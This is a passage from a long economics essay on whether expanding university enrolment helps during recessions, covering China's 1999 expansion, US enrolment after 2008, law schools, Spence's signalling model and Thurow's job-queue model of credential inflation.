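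There were an estimated one million ants. Universities had admitted about 23 million people between 1999 and 2005, so the ants were perhaps one in twenty of those who could have graduated by the time the book came out. Most would not show up in a study of unemployment because they had jobs, although badly paid ones. The book was written in 2009, so it also could not show how many later moved on, as Knight and colleagues' results suggest many did.

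Tang (2006) defended the expansion in *Some Questions about the Expanding College Enrollment in China*. He accepted that poor students could not pay the fees, that graduates were struggling to find work and that teaching had got worse in some universities, but he blamed these problems on what was left of the planned economy. He argued that China still sent fewer young people to university than other countries at its level of development, and that a degree was still one of the best investments a family could make.

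### Growth or policy?

Later evidence supports Tang's claim about the value of a degree. *Estimating Education and Labor Market Consequences of China's Higher Education Expansion* (2022) matched a 2013 survey of more than 8,000 adults with the number of university places each province offered each year. For every ten extra places per hundred 18-year-olds, people were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be in paid work, and their hourly pay was 4 to 5% higher. Among people who got a degree only because of the extra places, the degree raised hourly pay by 59 to 90%.

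That range is high, and it may overstate the return to a degree. The method assumes that extra places affected pay only by putting more people through university. If the provinces that added the most places were also those where young people's prospects were improving fastest for other reasons, the estimate wrongly attributes some of that improvement to the degree. The study includes controls for this, but they cannot be complete. A high return to the individual also does not show whether the degree added skill or only moved its holder ahead of other job applicants.

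Evidence from firms is more direct. Che and Zhang (2018), in *Human Capital, Technology Adoption and Firm Performance*, found that from 2003, when the first large group of graduates arrived, productivity grew faster in the manufacturing industries that relied most on educated workers, and those industries also adopted new technology faster. This suggests that the extra graduates had learned something useful. But China had joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which made foreign machinery cheaper and foreign markets easier to reach, and industries that employ many graduates may have gained more from that too.

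China's entry into the World Trade Organization makes it hard to say how much of the graduates' recovery was due to the policy. The economy grew by 10% or more in every year from 2003 to 2007, when the enlarged intakes were finishing their degrees. Ou and Zhao suggest that this growth, and the opening to trade, may explain why they found no rise in unemployment. The leaders could not have counted on joining when they made their decision in June 1999, because China and the United States had not yet agreed the terms.

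Economic growth was probably the main reason the graduates found jobs. Unemployment rose least in the big coastal cities, where the boom was strongest, and every study that found a recovery covers years when the whole country was booming. The expansion contributed by supplying graduates to a workforce that had very few. Even in 2010, only about 24% of Chinese workers had finished upper secondary school. Without the extra graduates, the boom might have pushed up the pay of a small educated group while firms that needed skilled staff grew more slowly.

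Batson (2017), in *The debate over the alleged higher education glut in China*, reported that Chinese commentators were still arguing about whether the country had produced too many graduates or had only begun to produce enough. China's experience after 1999 cannot settle that debate, because China tried the method in far better conditions than Italy's after 2008.

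## The rush into higher education after 2008

The number of students at American colleges and universities rose by 2.8 million between the autumns of 2007 and 2010, although nobody had planned an expansion as China's leaders had in 1999. The Great Recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, pushed US unemployment from 4.7% in September 2007 to 10.1% in October 2009. People who could not find work, or did not expect to, applied to colleges that had room for them, and federal grants and loans helped them pay.

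### Where the extra students went

Growth was strongest at community colleges, which are public and mainly teach two-year associate degrees and short certificates, and at for-profit colleges, many of which sell job training. The table's counts come from *Total fall enrollment in degree-granting postsecondary institutions* (2022), published by NCES, the federal education department's statistical agency. Enrolment was already growing before the recession, so the last column gives the growth from 2007 to 2010 minus the growth over the previous three years.

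| Type of institution | 2004 (millions) | 2007 | 2010 | 2019 | Extra growth, 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community colleges | 6.24 | 6.34 | 7.22 | 5.40 | 0.79 |
| For-profit colleges | 0.88 | 1.19 | 2.02 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Public four-year | 6.74 | 7.16 | 7.92 | 9.10 | 0.33 |
| Private non-profit | 3.41 | 3.57 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 0.12 |
| All | 17.27 | 18.26 | 21.02 | 19.63 | 1.78 |

The increase therefore exceeded the earlier trend by about 1.8 million students. Community colleges and for-profit colleges took three-quarters of them, though they had only about 40% of all students in 2007. Even 1.8 million probably overstates deferral, because the high-school class of 2008 was the country's largest ever, at about 3.2 million, as Long (2014) points out in *The Financial Crisis and College Enrollment*.

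Postgraduate study grew too. NCES (2023) counts 630,844 master's degrees awarded in 2007–08 and 755,967 in 2011–12, a rise of 20%, compared with 12% over the four years before. The number then hardly changed for three years.

Enrolment then fell almost as fast as it had risen. For-profit enrolment halved between 2010 and 2019, partly because the Obama administration regulated the industry more strictly. The official figures exaggerate the fall at community colleges, because some of them began to offer a few four-year degrees and were no longer counted as two-year colleges. Goodman and Winkelmann (2025), in *Labor Market Strength and Declining Community College Enrollment*, kept these colleges in the two-year group and found that enrolment fell by 21% between 2010 and 2023, not the official 37%.

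### How strongly enrolment follows unemployment

A recession lowers the cost of studying, because students give up less pay, but it also leaves them and their parents with less money to live on while they study. Dellas and Sakellaris (2003), in *On the cyclicality of schooling*, modelled these opposing effects and tested which was stronger, using the US government's October household survey for 1968 to 1988. Among high-school graduates aged 18 to 22, college enrolment rose by about 2% when unemployment rose by one percentage point.

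They also estimated that in October 1982, when unemployment was 1.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier, about 232,000 people were in college because of the recession. Employment had fallen by 1.16 million over the same twelve months. The extra enrolment among people of that age offset at most about a fifth of that fall, since some of the students would have had jobs anyway.

The same rule works fairly well for the Great Recession. Unemployment rose by about 5.4 percentage points, which implies 11% more students. Enrolment in 2010 was about 9% above its earlier path. The match is partly luck, because many students who enrolled after 2008 were older than 22.

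Long used difference-in-differences to compare colleges in states where unemployment had risen by at least 6.5 points with colleges elsewhere, before and after the recession began. Her data covered 3,374 colleges from 2004–05 to 2009–10. Colleges in the worst-hit states gained about 88 more students each than the others, or 1.7% of an average college's enrolment, but this estimate is only weakly significant. When she defined the worst-hit states by falling house prices instead, the gain was 96 students and the evidence was stronger.

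These effects look small because almost every state had a recession, so her method measures only the difference between harder-hit and less affected states. Her study also stops in 2009–10, a year before enrolment peaked. Her more important finding for deferral is that colleges shifted towards part-time students after the recession began, since many part-timers stay in the labour force.

Goodman and Winkelmann compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. In data from 1990 to 2007, a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment raised the number of first-time students by 2.1% at community colleges and by 4.0% or 1.1% at for-profit colleges, depending on whether larger counties were given more weight. Four-year colleges did not gain students. The effect on community colleges had faded by the second year after the shock, although local unemployment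 usually stayed high for longer.

Bičáková, Cortes and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Unpacking the Countercyclicality of Post-Secondary Enrollment in the United States*. In survey data for 18- to 24-year-olds from 1977 to 2023, they found that a one-point rise in unemployment put an extra 0.5% of young men in college, most of them at four-year institutions. Among young women, only enrolment at two-year colleges rose. These findings are compatible with Goodman and Winkelmann's because Goodman and Winkelmann counted people starting college for the first time, whereas most of the extra men in the survey data were already students and stayed longer.

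The enrolment response after 2008 was larger than in earlier recessions. Barr and Turner (2013), in *Expanding Enrollments and Contracting State Budgets*, found that much of the growth came outside the most selective institutions. By Long's account, they attributed the size of the response to unusually generous student grants and longer unemployment benefits. Barr and Turner (2015), in *Out of work and into school*, found that people who had lost their jobs were more likely to enrol the longer their benefits lasted. Recipients must normally look for work, but states can waive that rule for approved training, so a laid-off machinist could keep receiving benefits while retraining.

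### Who paid

The federal government paid for much of the boom, and students borrowed for much of the rest. The Pell Grant, which students from low-income families do not have to repay, is the largest federal programme of need-based aid. Long reports that spending on it rose from $15.9 billion in 2007–08 to $37.0 billion in 2010–11. Federal student loans rose by much more in dollar terms, from $74.6 billion to $110.4 billion over the same period.

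States were cutting back at the same time, because tax revenue had fallen sharply and most of them have to balance their budgets. CBPP's *Recent Deep State Higher Education Cuts May Harm Students and the Economy* puts state spending per student in 2013 at 28% below its 2008 level, after inflation. Part of that fall came from the rise in student numbers. Public colleges made up some of the lost money by charging more. The published price of a public four-year college rose by 27% in real terms between 2007–08 and 2011–12, and in California it rose by 38% in two years.

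People kept enrolling despite higher prices because grants covered much of the increase for the poorest students. But many students took on debt for courses they had chosen because they had few alternatives, and the debt was hardest on those who did not finish.

### Finishing, and owing

Many newly unemployed people saw a degree as "a buffer against hard times", according to a National Student Clearinghouse report quoted in *Recession and Completion* (2014), a notice from AACRAO, the American association of college registrars. The Clearinghouse can follow students who change colleges or move to another state. Its report found that 55.0% of students who started in autumn 2008 had finished a course within six years, compared with 56.1% of those who started a year earlier. This small fall doesn't show whether the recession brought in weaker students or crowded colleges served everyone worse.

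Completion was a bigger problem at community colleges, where only 21% of the students who started in 2009 finished within three years. Goodman and Winkelmann argue that people who enrol because jobs are scarce mostly leave without a degree. They note that the share of 25-year-olds whose highest qualification was an associate degree stayed at 8 to 9% from 2010 to 2023, even though enrolment fell sharply.

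That conclusion may be too strong. Colleges awarded 36% more associate degrees in 2011–12 than in 2007–08, by NCES's count, compared with a 13% rise over the previous four years. Many of these graduates were older than 25, and others went on to a bachelor's degree, so a survey of 25-year-olds whose highest qualification is an associate degree would miss them. In one of Goodman and Winkelmann's estimates, which runs to 2019 and weights all counties equally, high unemployment led to more associate degrees two to four years later, but the effect disappears when more populous counties get more weight. Perhaps a substantial minority of the extra students finished.

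Students at for-profit colleges did worst. *A Crisis in Student Loans?* (Looney and Yannelis, 2015) linked federal loan records to tax data. Borrowers from for-profit and two-year colleges made up almost half of those who left college and began repaying in 2011, but about 70% of those who defaulted. The typical for-profit borrower earned about $21,000 two years after leaving.

In *Gainfully Employed?*, Cellini and Turner (2019) matched for-profit certificate students to similar students at public colleges and compared how each group's earnings changed. They matched students because for-profits might have enrolled people who would have struggled anyway. The for-profit students were slightly less likely to have a job afterwards, and those with jobs earned 11% less, even though their courses cost far more.

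### Law schools

Law school is the clearest example of how waiting out a recession by studying can go wrong. A US law degree takes three years after a bachelor's degree. The number of entrance tests taken reached a record of about 171,500 in the year to mid-2010. First-year intake rose from 49,082 in 2007 to 52,488 in 2010, according to the American Bar Association, which accredits the schools.

Meanwhile, law firms had laid off staff and cut recruitment. Nine months after graduating, only about 55% of the class of 2011 had long-term, full-time jobs that required them to be qualified lawyers. The median starting salary fell from $72,000 for the class of 2009 to $60,000 for the class of 2011. Graduates who had borrowed for private law school owed about $125,000 on average. The federal government would lend students the full cost, which the 2026 loan limits no longer allow at the most expensive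 schools.

This glut came mostly from a shortage of jobs rather than the rise in enrolment. Intake rose by only 7% between 2007 and 2010. The students who started in 2010 graduated in 2013, when about 57% of a class of 46,800 found jobs as lawyers. If intake had stayed at its 2007 level, that class would have been about 3,000 smaller and about 61% of it would have found such jobs. Students who enrolled during the recession had expected the shortage to be over by the time they graduated.

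Applicants noticed, and their number fell from about 88,000 in 2010 to about 54,000 in 2015. First-year intake fell by 29%, to roughly 37,000. By the class of 2018, about 70% of graduates were finding lawyers' jobs within the same period. There were fewer such jobs than in 2013, about 24,000 compared with nearly 27,000, but the class was more than a quarter smaller. In the 1970s, Richard Freeman described this kind of cycle among lawyers and engineers and called it a cobweb. Students choose a subject based on the current job market but enter that market years later, together with everyone else who made the same choice.

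A law degree may still have been worth having. Simkovic and McIntyre (2014), in *The Economic Value of a Law Degree*, compared law graduates with similar people who had only a bachelor's degree, and estimated a median lifetime gain of about $610,000 before tax and tuition. Critics objected that the data covered people who had graduated by 2008. Simkovic and McIntyre later found, in *Timing Law School*, that high unemployment at graduation lowered the earnings premium from a law degree for the first few years, after which the difference faded. A graduate who could manage the repayments during those years may have come out ahead, but the median gain was little help to someone who owed $125,000 and never practised law.

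### What starting work in a slump costs

Whether these students chose badly depends on what would have happened if they had gone straight to work. They were trying to avoid scarring, the lasting harm to earnings and job prospects that can come from starting work in a recession.

Lisa Kahn (2010), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Each additional percentage point of national unemployment in the year they graduated lowered their starting pay by 6 to 7%. Fifteen years later, they still earned about 2.5% less for each point. These effects are large but come from a small sample of men who graduated around one very deep recession.

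*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) used much better data, linking the university and tax records of Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995. A typical recession, in which unemployment rose by 5 points, cut their initial earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. In total it came to about 5% of ten years' earnings, or half a year's pay, close to the loss assumed in the earlier example of the 22-year-old graduate.

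The Canadian study also found that graduates who started in a slump took jobs at firms that paid less, and caught up by moving to better firms. Those with the strongest qualifications moved within a few years, while some of those with the weakest never did.

*Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2019) covers people at every level of education who entered the US job market between 1976 and 2015. Earnings losses again lasted about ten years, and were largest for non-white workers and people who had not finished high school. This strengthens the case for keeping school-leavers in education during a slump, since they lose more than graduates do by starting work then. It adds little to the case for a master's degree, which, as the earlier example showed, costs far more than the half-year's pay at stake.

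Waiting also did not reliably avoid the loss. Someone who started a two-year master's in autumn 2009 finished in 2011, when US unemployment was still about 9%. Jesse Rothstein found in *The Lost Generation?* that college graduates who entered the job market during the Great Recession were less likely to have jobs than earlier graduates had been at the same age, even years later. But the decline had begun with people who started work in about 2005, and it continued among those who started after the economy had recovered. If Rothstein is right, the recession did not cause all of the difficulty graduates faced after 2008, and waiting for a recovery would not have avoided the rest.

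### Slumps that outlasted the course

In Spain, unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 18% in 2009 and 26% in 2013, so a student who started a four-year degree in 2009 to wait out the recession graduated into the worst year of the crisis. During the housing boom, many Spanish boys had left school early to work on building sites. After that work disappeared, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had left education with no more than lower secondary schooling fell from about 32% in 2008 to 20% in 2015.

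Even so, it is hard to say they should have done something else. More than half of young Spaniards in the labour force were unemployed in 2013, so most of those who stayed in education gave up little pay. Going to university let them put off looking for work, but it could not shorten Spain's six-year slump.

China's government acted more directly. In 2009 it added 50,000 full-time places on professional master's courses, which prepare students for particular occupations, and reserved them for that year's graduates. About 6.1 million students graduated that summer, so there was room for fewer than one in a hundred of them. But the places remained after the emergency, and by 2017 more than half of all new master's students in China were on professional courses. Exports and construction recovered quickly after a huge government stimulus, so the first of these students, unlike the Spanish ones,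 graduated into a growing economy.

### Which courses paid

At the cheaper end of American higher education, whether enrolling was a good choice depended on the price and on whether the student finished. A community college student who had a Pell Grant and dropped out after a year might have lost little, while a for-profit student who dropped out usually had a loan to repay. Among students who finished, certificates and associate degrees in nursing and other health occupations tended to raise earnings much more than those in general studies.

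Even people who enrolled in a hurry could choose well. Goodman and Winkelmann cite Foote and Grosz (2020), who found that for every 100 workers laid off, about three more people enrolled at two-year colleges, and that the extra certificates and degrees were concentrated in fields where they raised pay most. But Goodman and Winkelmann also cite Schulze (2024), who found that adults on the borderline of enrolling in community college during the Great Recession gained little from it or even lost.

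For master's degrees, the best evidence comes from Ohio. Minaya, Scott-Clayton and Zhou (2022) compared students' earnings before and after enrolment and found a gain of about 12% after seven years. That is somewhat more than the raise of nearly 9% that the 22-year-old in the earlier example needed. But gains varied widely between fields, and in some a typical student would not have recovered the cost.

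Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2016), in *Cashier or Consultant?*, found that graduates in high-paying subjects lost a smaller share of their earnings when they started work in a recession. Engineering graduates in 2009 had the least reason to wait out the recession in a master's programme, but were also the most likely to find one that raised their earnings. Graduates in low-paying subjects had more reason to keep studying, but the postgraduate courses most open to them often led back to the same few jobs.

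## What employers learn from a degree

Job seekers who enrol at university eventually return to the job market with degrees. How much this helps the economy depends on whether employers pay graduates more for skills they gained by studying (human capital) or for ability they already had (signalling). The student gains either way. Economists call the effect of study on a person's pay the private return and its effect on what the person produces the social return. The difference between the two is the value of the signal.

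### Spence's model

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a degree can act as a signal even if it teaches nothing. In its model, employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. If they could, they would pay an able person D more over a career. Study does not make anyone more productive, and less able people find it harder. Counting fees, lost pay and effort, a year of study costs a less able person cL and an able person a smaller amount, cH.

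Suppose employers believe that everyone with a degree of length y is able and everyone without one is not, and pay accordingly. A less able person who gets the degree gains D and bears a cost of cL × y, so the degree is not worth getting if cL × y is at least D. An able person bears a cost of only cH × y, so the degree is worth getting if cH × y is at most D. The degree separates the two groups only if both conditions hold:

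D/cL ≤ y ≤ D/cH

Within this range, employers find that graduates are more productive, so they keep paying extra for the degree, and the next group of applicants makes the same choices.

In Spence's example, the less able produce 1 and the able produce 2, so D = 1. A year of study costs the less able 1 and the able 0.5. D/cL is therefore 1 and D/cH is 2, so a degree of any length from 1 to 2 years can separate the two groups. The table shows each person's pay minus the cost of any study, if employers pay 2 with a degree and 1 without.

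| Length of degree (y) | Less able person keeps | Able person keeps | Who enrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the able |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

The shortest degree fails because everyone would find it worth getting, so employers would soon notice that many graduates produce only 1 and stop paying graduates 2.

A degree of length 2 sorts people no better than one of length 1, but it costs the able twice as much. Sorting can leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are able, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5 when nobody has a degree. With a degree of length 1.5, the less able get 1, and the able get 2 but keep only 1.25 after the cost of the degree. The able gain only if they are a small enough minority. If they make up a fifth of applicants, the average wage without degrees is 1.2, so 1.25 leaves them slightly better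 off.

Spence also found that a job requirement can persist even if employers learn nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are able, and employers assume that anyone without a short course of length 0.4 is less able. If everyone takes the course, employers pay everyone 1.5. Less able people keep 1.1 after subtracting 0.4 for the course, which is more than the 1 paid to people without it. Nobody has a reason to skip the course, so employers never meet an able applicant without it and never discover that their assumption is wrong.

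### When more people can get the degree

Expansion can weaken the signal by lowering the cost of study. If a government subsidises places and opens easier courses, the cost of a year's study for less able students might fall from 1 to 0.6. A degree of length 1.5 then costs them 0.9, and they still expect to gain 1 from it, so they enrol, and the degree no longer distinguishes them from more able students. It would have to last at least 1.67 years to do so again. A slump has a similar effect without any change in policy, because students give up less pay to study.

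Universities also select students by exam, so expansion matters even if costs stay the same. Suppose that of 100 school-leavers, 30 are able and produce 2 units each, and the other 70 produce 1. If universities have 20 places and fill them all with able students, the average graduate produces 2 and the average non-graduate 1.125, because ten able people missed out. If the number of places rises to 50 and universities admit all 30 able people and 20 of the others, the average falls to 1.6 for graduates and 1 for non-graduates. Employers then have reason to pay both groups less, though nobody has become less productive.

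This depends on who the extra students are. If universities added only ten places and gave them to the able people who had missed out, perhaps because they couldn't afford the fees, graduates would still produce 2 on average and the signal would become stronger. An expansion weakens the signal when it admits people whom universities would earlier have rejected for lack of ability.

The example also shows why expanding universities might hurt people without degrees. Kelly Bedard tested a version of this in 2001 with American data from the late 1960s and early 1970s. When a university is nearby, more of the ablest pupils go on to it, so a high-school diploma alone becomes a sign of lower ability, and pupils who would have stopped at the diploma have less reason to finish school. Bedard found that more pupils dropped out of high school in areas with universities, which is hard to explain if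 schooling only builds skill. Kevin Lang and David Kropp found in 1986 that when American states raised the school-leaving age, older pupils whom the law did not affect also stayed on longer, perhaps to keep ahead of the rest. Kaymak (2025), in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education*, points out that such studies show signalling plays a part but do not measure its size.

### Extra pay for finishing

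The final year of a degree raises pay far more than the earlier years do. Economists call this a sheepskin effect, after the material once used for diplomas. If study built skill steadily, each year would raise pay by a similar amount, even for students who left early.

In *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025) followed 1,176 white American men between 1981 and 2016. Each year of schooling went with 3 to 4% higher hourly pay, and a college degree with about 24% more on top of that. At those rates, someone with three years of college and no degree would earn about 10% more than someone who never went, and someone with a four-year degree would earn nearly 40% more.

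Some of that gap exists because abler people are more likely to finish. Kejriwal and colleagues estimated each man's ability from the pattern of his earnings over time instead of from a test. The college degree was still worth 14 to 17%, but the effect of an ordinary year of schooling fell almost to zero. Of the apparent return to schooling, they attributed 47% to ability, 39% to diplomas and 14% to skill. Leaving ability aside, the diploma signal accounts for about three-quarters of the return.

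That share is probably too high, because it counts the whole effect of a diploma as a signal. Graduates may earn more than dropouts because they learned more, and students who find they are learning little often leave. *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (Huntington-Klein, 2018) simulates a four-year college whose students all start with the same ability. They learn at different rates, and each year the college fails the tenth who have learned least. Pay depends only on skill. The second and third years raised pay by about 30% each, and the final year raised it by 115%. This is a large sheepskin effect, even though the students had no differences in prior ability to signal. Kejriwal and colleagues' method also relies on men who earned a wage both before and after gaining more schooling, so it may not apply to students who go straight from school to a degree.

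A cleaner test compares people with similar skills, only some of whom have a diploma. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) did this using American high-school exit exams, which pupils must pass to graduate. Pupils who pass by one mark have learned about as much as those who fail by one mark, so a gap in their later earnings would measure the diploma's value as a signal. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of such a gap.

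This is strong evidence about high-school diplomas, but it is hard to apply to universities. Kejriwal and colleagues also found almost no signal from high school, while the college degree accounted for nearly all of the diploma effect. Studies of school qualifications also disagree with one another. John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett (2000) studied the GED, an exam for people who left high school early. Pass marks varied by state, so people with the same score could have the certificate in one state but not in another. The certificate raised the pay of young white dropouts by 10 to 19%, but had no clear effect for minority dropouts.

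### How long the first impression lasts

Employers who use a degree to guess at ability should rely on it less as they get to know a worker. Altonji and Pierret (2001) tested this in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, using survey data on 2,976 American men. The survey included armed forces aptitude test scores that employers had not seen. When the men started work, each year of schooling raised pay by 8.3%, while the test score made no difference. Ten years later, the effect of a year of schooling had fallen to 6.0%, and a man who had scored higher than about five in six of the others earned 6.9% more than an average scorer. Older siblings' pay likewise did not predict the men's starting pay but did predict their pay ten years later.

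Altonji and Pierret could not rule out that more able men received more training at work, which would also make test scores matter more over time. But training does not easily explain why schooling came to matter less.

The value of a degree as a signal depends on how fast employers learn what workers can do. In *The Speed of Employer Learning*, Lange (2007) estimated that employers' initial errors about workers halve within three years. In his model, the part of the first impression that remains after t years is roughly 3/(3 + t), which is three-quarters after one year, half after three and a quarter after nine. Suppose a year of study is purely a signal and raises starting pay by 10%. Over a forty-year career at otherwise flat pay, this adds about 0.85 of a year's pay, which is less than the student gave up to study. A skill that raised pay by 10% throughout would add four years' pay. Assuming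 that students stay in education only as long as it pays, Lange concluded that signalling makes up less than 25% of the gains from schooling under most plausible assumptions. Huntington-Klein puts Lange's upper limit at 45% on the assumptions most favourable to signalling.

Newer evidence weakens this conclusion. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, repeated the estimate for Americans born between 1980 and 1984, who started work around the early 2000s. Employers took about eight years to halve their errors about this group, compared with three in the earlier estimate. At that speed, the same 10% signal would be worth about 1.5 years' pay. Ablay and Lange still think signalling makes up at most about 25% of the return, but they call the evidence narrow.

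Employers may be able to see a graduate's ability almost at once, from things such as the college's name, the subject and the grades. Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer and Aurel Hizmo (2010) reached this conclusion by splitting the same kind of American data by education. Among men with only a high-school education, test scores hardly affected starting pay but mattered more with experience. Among college graduates, they strongly affected pay from the start, and the effect barely changed with experience. Other economists dispute the finding. If it is right, Lange's method may miss much of what a degree signals, because employers would have nothing left to learn about graduates' ability. It also suggests that employers can still tell graduates apart after an expansion by looking at where they studied. Knight and colleagues' finding that entrance-exam scores had a larger effect on the pay of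 young Chinese graduates would fit this.

A graduate who gets a good first job because of the degree learns things there that an equally able person without a degree never gets the chance to learn. After ten years the graduate is more productive as a result, and an economist looking at the pay data would attribute the whole difference to skills learned at university. *The speed of employer learning and job market signalling revisited* (2006) adds that a degree can be a valuable signal even if employers learn about workers quickly, as long as they never learn everything about them.

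### Splitting the return into skill and signal

In Norway, differences in what employers knew made it possible to measure both parts. Between 1960 and 1975 the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but municipalities made the change in different years. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, assumed that employers knew when the main town in their area had changed, because it was local news, and so would not have taken the extra schooling of men from that town as a sign of ability. Employers were unlikely to know the dates for the small municipalities around it, so they might give men from those places credit for staying in school when the law had required it.

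The results, from more than 700,000 men, fit this reasoning. For men from the small municipalities, an extra year of schooling raised starting pay by about 20%, but the effect dropped steeply in the first five years and settled at about 5.5%. For men from the main towns, the effect averaged 8.8% and did not clearly fall. Combining the two, Aryal and colleagues estimated that a year of schooling gave a private return of 7.9%, about 70% of it from skill and 30% from signalling.

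This is the most direct estimate available, but it depends on a guess about what employers knew fifty years ago. The long-run gains differed between the two groups, so schooling may have been worth more in the towns. The reform also added an eighth and ninth year of school, which may build skill differently from a bachelor's degree.

Kaymak reached a similar answer by comparing American occupations. In some, employers can judge a worker's ability at the interview or soon after, so a signal is worth little, while in others they take much longer. Kaymak used differences in schooling, ability and pay between these occupations to estimate that an extra year of education raises productivity by 6.4% and adds another 2.4% to pay through signalling.

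The best evidence on whether employers pay for skills learned at university comes from Colombia, where a leading university cut the coursework required for its economics and business degrees. Carolina Arteaga (2018) found that the students were as able as before, but that pay fell by about 16% for economics graduates and 13% for business graduates. If the degree had only signalled who could get into the university, pay should not have changed. However, Huntington-Klein notes that top employers in the region gave applicants written tests on some of the material the university had dropped, so graduates may have lost pay because they did badly in those tests, whether or not the material was useful at work.

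### Caplan's 80%

The best-known case for signalling comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), he attributed about 80% of the return to education to signalling and 20% to skill. He acknowledged on Econlib in 2013 that very few labour economists would accept anything close to that. Fabian Lange and Robert Topel concluded in a 2006 review that the data offered little support for signalling.

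Caplan bases his case for signaling partly on sheepskin effects and partly on what students study. In *A Brief Letter on Signaling*, published on Bet On It, he argues that students spend much of their time on subjects that hardly any job uses, and that most research on the return to education cannot separate the effect of skills from the effect of signaling. He also cites evidence that students forget much of what they learn and rarely apply it outside the subject they learned it in.

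Some of Caplan's critics ask why employers would keep paying for a mere signal. Marginal Revolution's *When are signaling and human capital theories of education observationally equivalent?* (2011) gives the example of a man with a fake Harvard diploma. He might get a first job fit for a Harvard graduate, but his employer would soon find out how little he could do, and within a few years he would earn what he was worth. Caplan replies that a good first job has lasting benefits. Others ask why employers don't replace an expensive degree with a cheap test. He replies that a degree also shows conscientiousness and a willingness to conform, which a test cannot establish in an afternoon.

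Caplan may be right that little of a history course is useful in a bank. But students may also learn to write clearly and meet deadlines, and a test of what they remember from lectures would not measure those skills. His 80% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the fall in pay in Colombia.

Huntington-Klein doubts that anyone can settle the split between skills and signalling. Lange's upper limit for signalling is 45%, while Caplan's most cautious estimate is at least 50%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Most evidence fits both accounts. If a student learns Shakespeare and impresses an interviewer with a quotation, university taught the skill that got the job, but that skill may be useless at work. Neither account defines ability precisely enough to test, so someone can always object that a study measured the wrong kind. Results for Norwegian schoolboys also may not hold for American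 graduates.

The estimates are still useful as a range. Studies that measure both skills and signalling find that signalling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the return, but they mostly concern years of schooling in general. Estimates for the college degree itself vary more. Hanming Fang (2006) estimated that signalling explained about a third of the American college premium when graduates started work. Kejriwal and colleagues estimated that it explained three-quarters of the return to schooling as a whole, nearly all of it from the college degree. Fang's figure is more plausible, because Kejriwal and colleagues treat everything that finishing a degree adds to pay as a signal. All of these estimates come from people who studied before generative AI.

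### What this means for enrolment as a buffer

Under the human capital account, university study adds to what the country can produce if the teaching is good enough, which was doubtful in many of China's fast-growing colleges. A school-leaver who studies for four years and then works for 40, instead of working for 44, has to be 10% more productive in each working year to make up for the lost output, leaving aside the cost of teaching. At Kaymak's 6.4% a year, four years of study raise productivity by about 28%, well above the 10% needed.

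Kejriwal and colleagues' figures imply that skill accounts for only 14% of a return of about 8% per year of study. If so, four years of study raise productivity by about 4.5%, and the country loses output unless the school-leaver would have been out of work for more than two of those years. That is possible in a deep slump, and someone else may take the job that the student would have had. So keeping people at university can make sense even if they learn little, but only while jobs are scarce.

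Signalling raises output in one way, by helping employers put people in jobs that suit them, but this benefit shrinks if an expansion makes the degree less informative. Graetz argues that a weak signal can also make students learn too little, because employers who can't see a person's skills clearly reward extra learning by less than it is worth. Graetz concludes that people probably spend too long in school but learn too little there. A government that took this seriously would worry less about the number of places than about whether employers can see what students have learned.

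If studying adds no skill, the extra graduates only move ahead of applicants without degrees, some of whom will be young people who could not afford to spend the slump at university.

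## How more graduates raise the entry requirements for jobs

In *Generating Inequality* (1975), the American economist Lester Thurow described the labour market as a queue in which workers compete mainly for position, rather than by offering to work for less. Each job comes with a wage, and people mostly learn the work after they start, so employers want the applicants who will cost least to train, and they treat a degree as evidence of that. Graduates therefore stand near the front and get the best jobs. If more people get degrees, the order of the queue may change, but the number of good jobs stays the same.

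### The queue in numbers

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 jobs. Thirty of the jobs are graduate-type, such as analyst or account manager, and pay 3,000 a month. Forty are middling, such as clerk or shop supervisor, and pay 2,200. The other thirty, such as cleaner or packer, pay 1,600. Twenty workers have degrees, and all of them get graduate-type jobs. The other ten graduate-type jobs go to people without degrees.

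Now the number of graduates rises to fifty, while the jobs stay the same. Thirty graduates fill all the graduate-type jobs, and the other twenty have to take middling jobs that people without degrees used to hold. An employer who needs a clerk now gets graduate applicants who will accept 2,200 because the alternative is 1,600. She can require a degree and still fill the job at the same wage. This is credential inflation, because the job now requires a degree although the work has not changed.

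Expanding enrolment may leave everyone in the same job they would have had without it. If the thirty extra students are the people who would have got the best jobs open to non-graduates, they graduate into those same jobs, ten of them graduate-type and twenty middling. Together they spend 120 years on four-year courses. In a slump, they would have spent some of those years looking for work anyway, which is the argument for deferral. If the extra students come from further back in the queue, each one who gets a better job pushes someone else into a worse one.

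The table shows why people keep enrolling. It assumes employers can see only whether an applicant has a degree, so chance decides who gets which job among graduates and among non-graduates.

| Graduates among the 100 workers | Graduates outside graduate-type jobs | Average graduate pay | Average pay without a degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,075 | 925 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,680 | 1,840 | 840 |
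| 70 | 40 | 2,543 | 1,600 | 943 |

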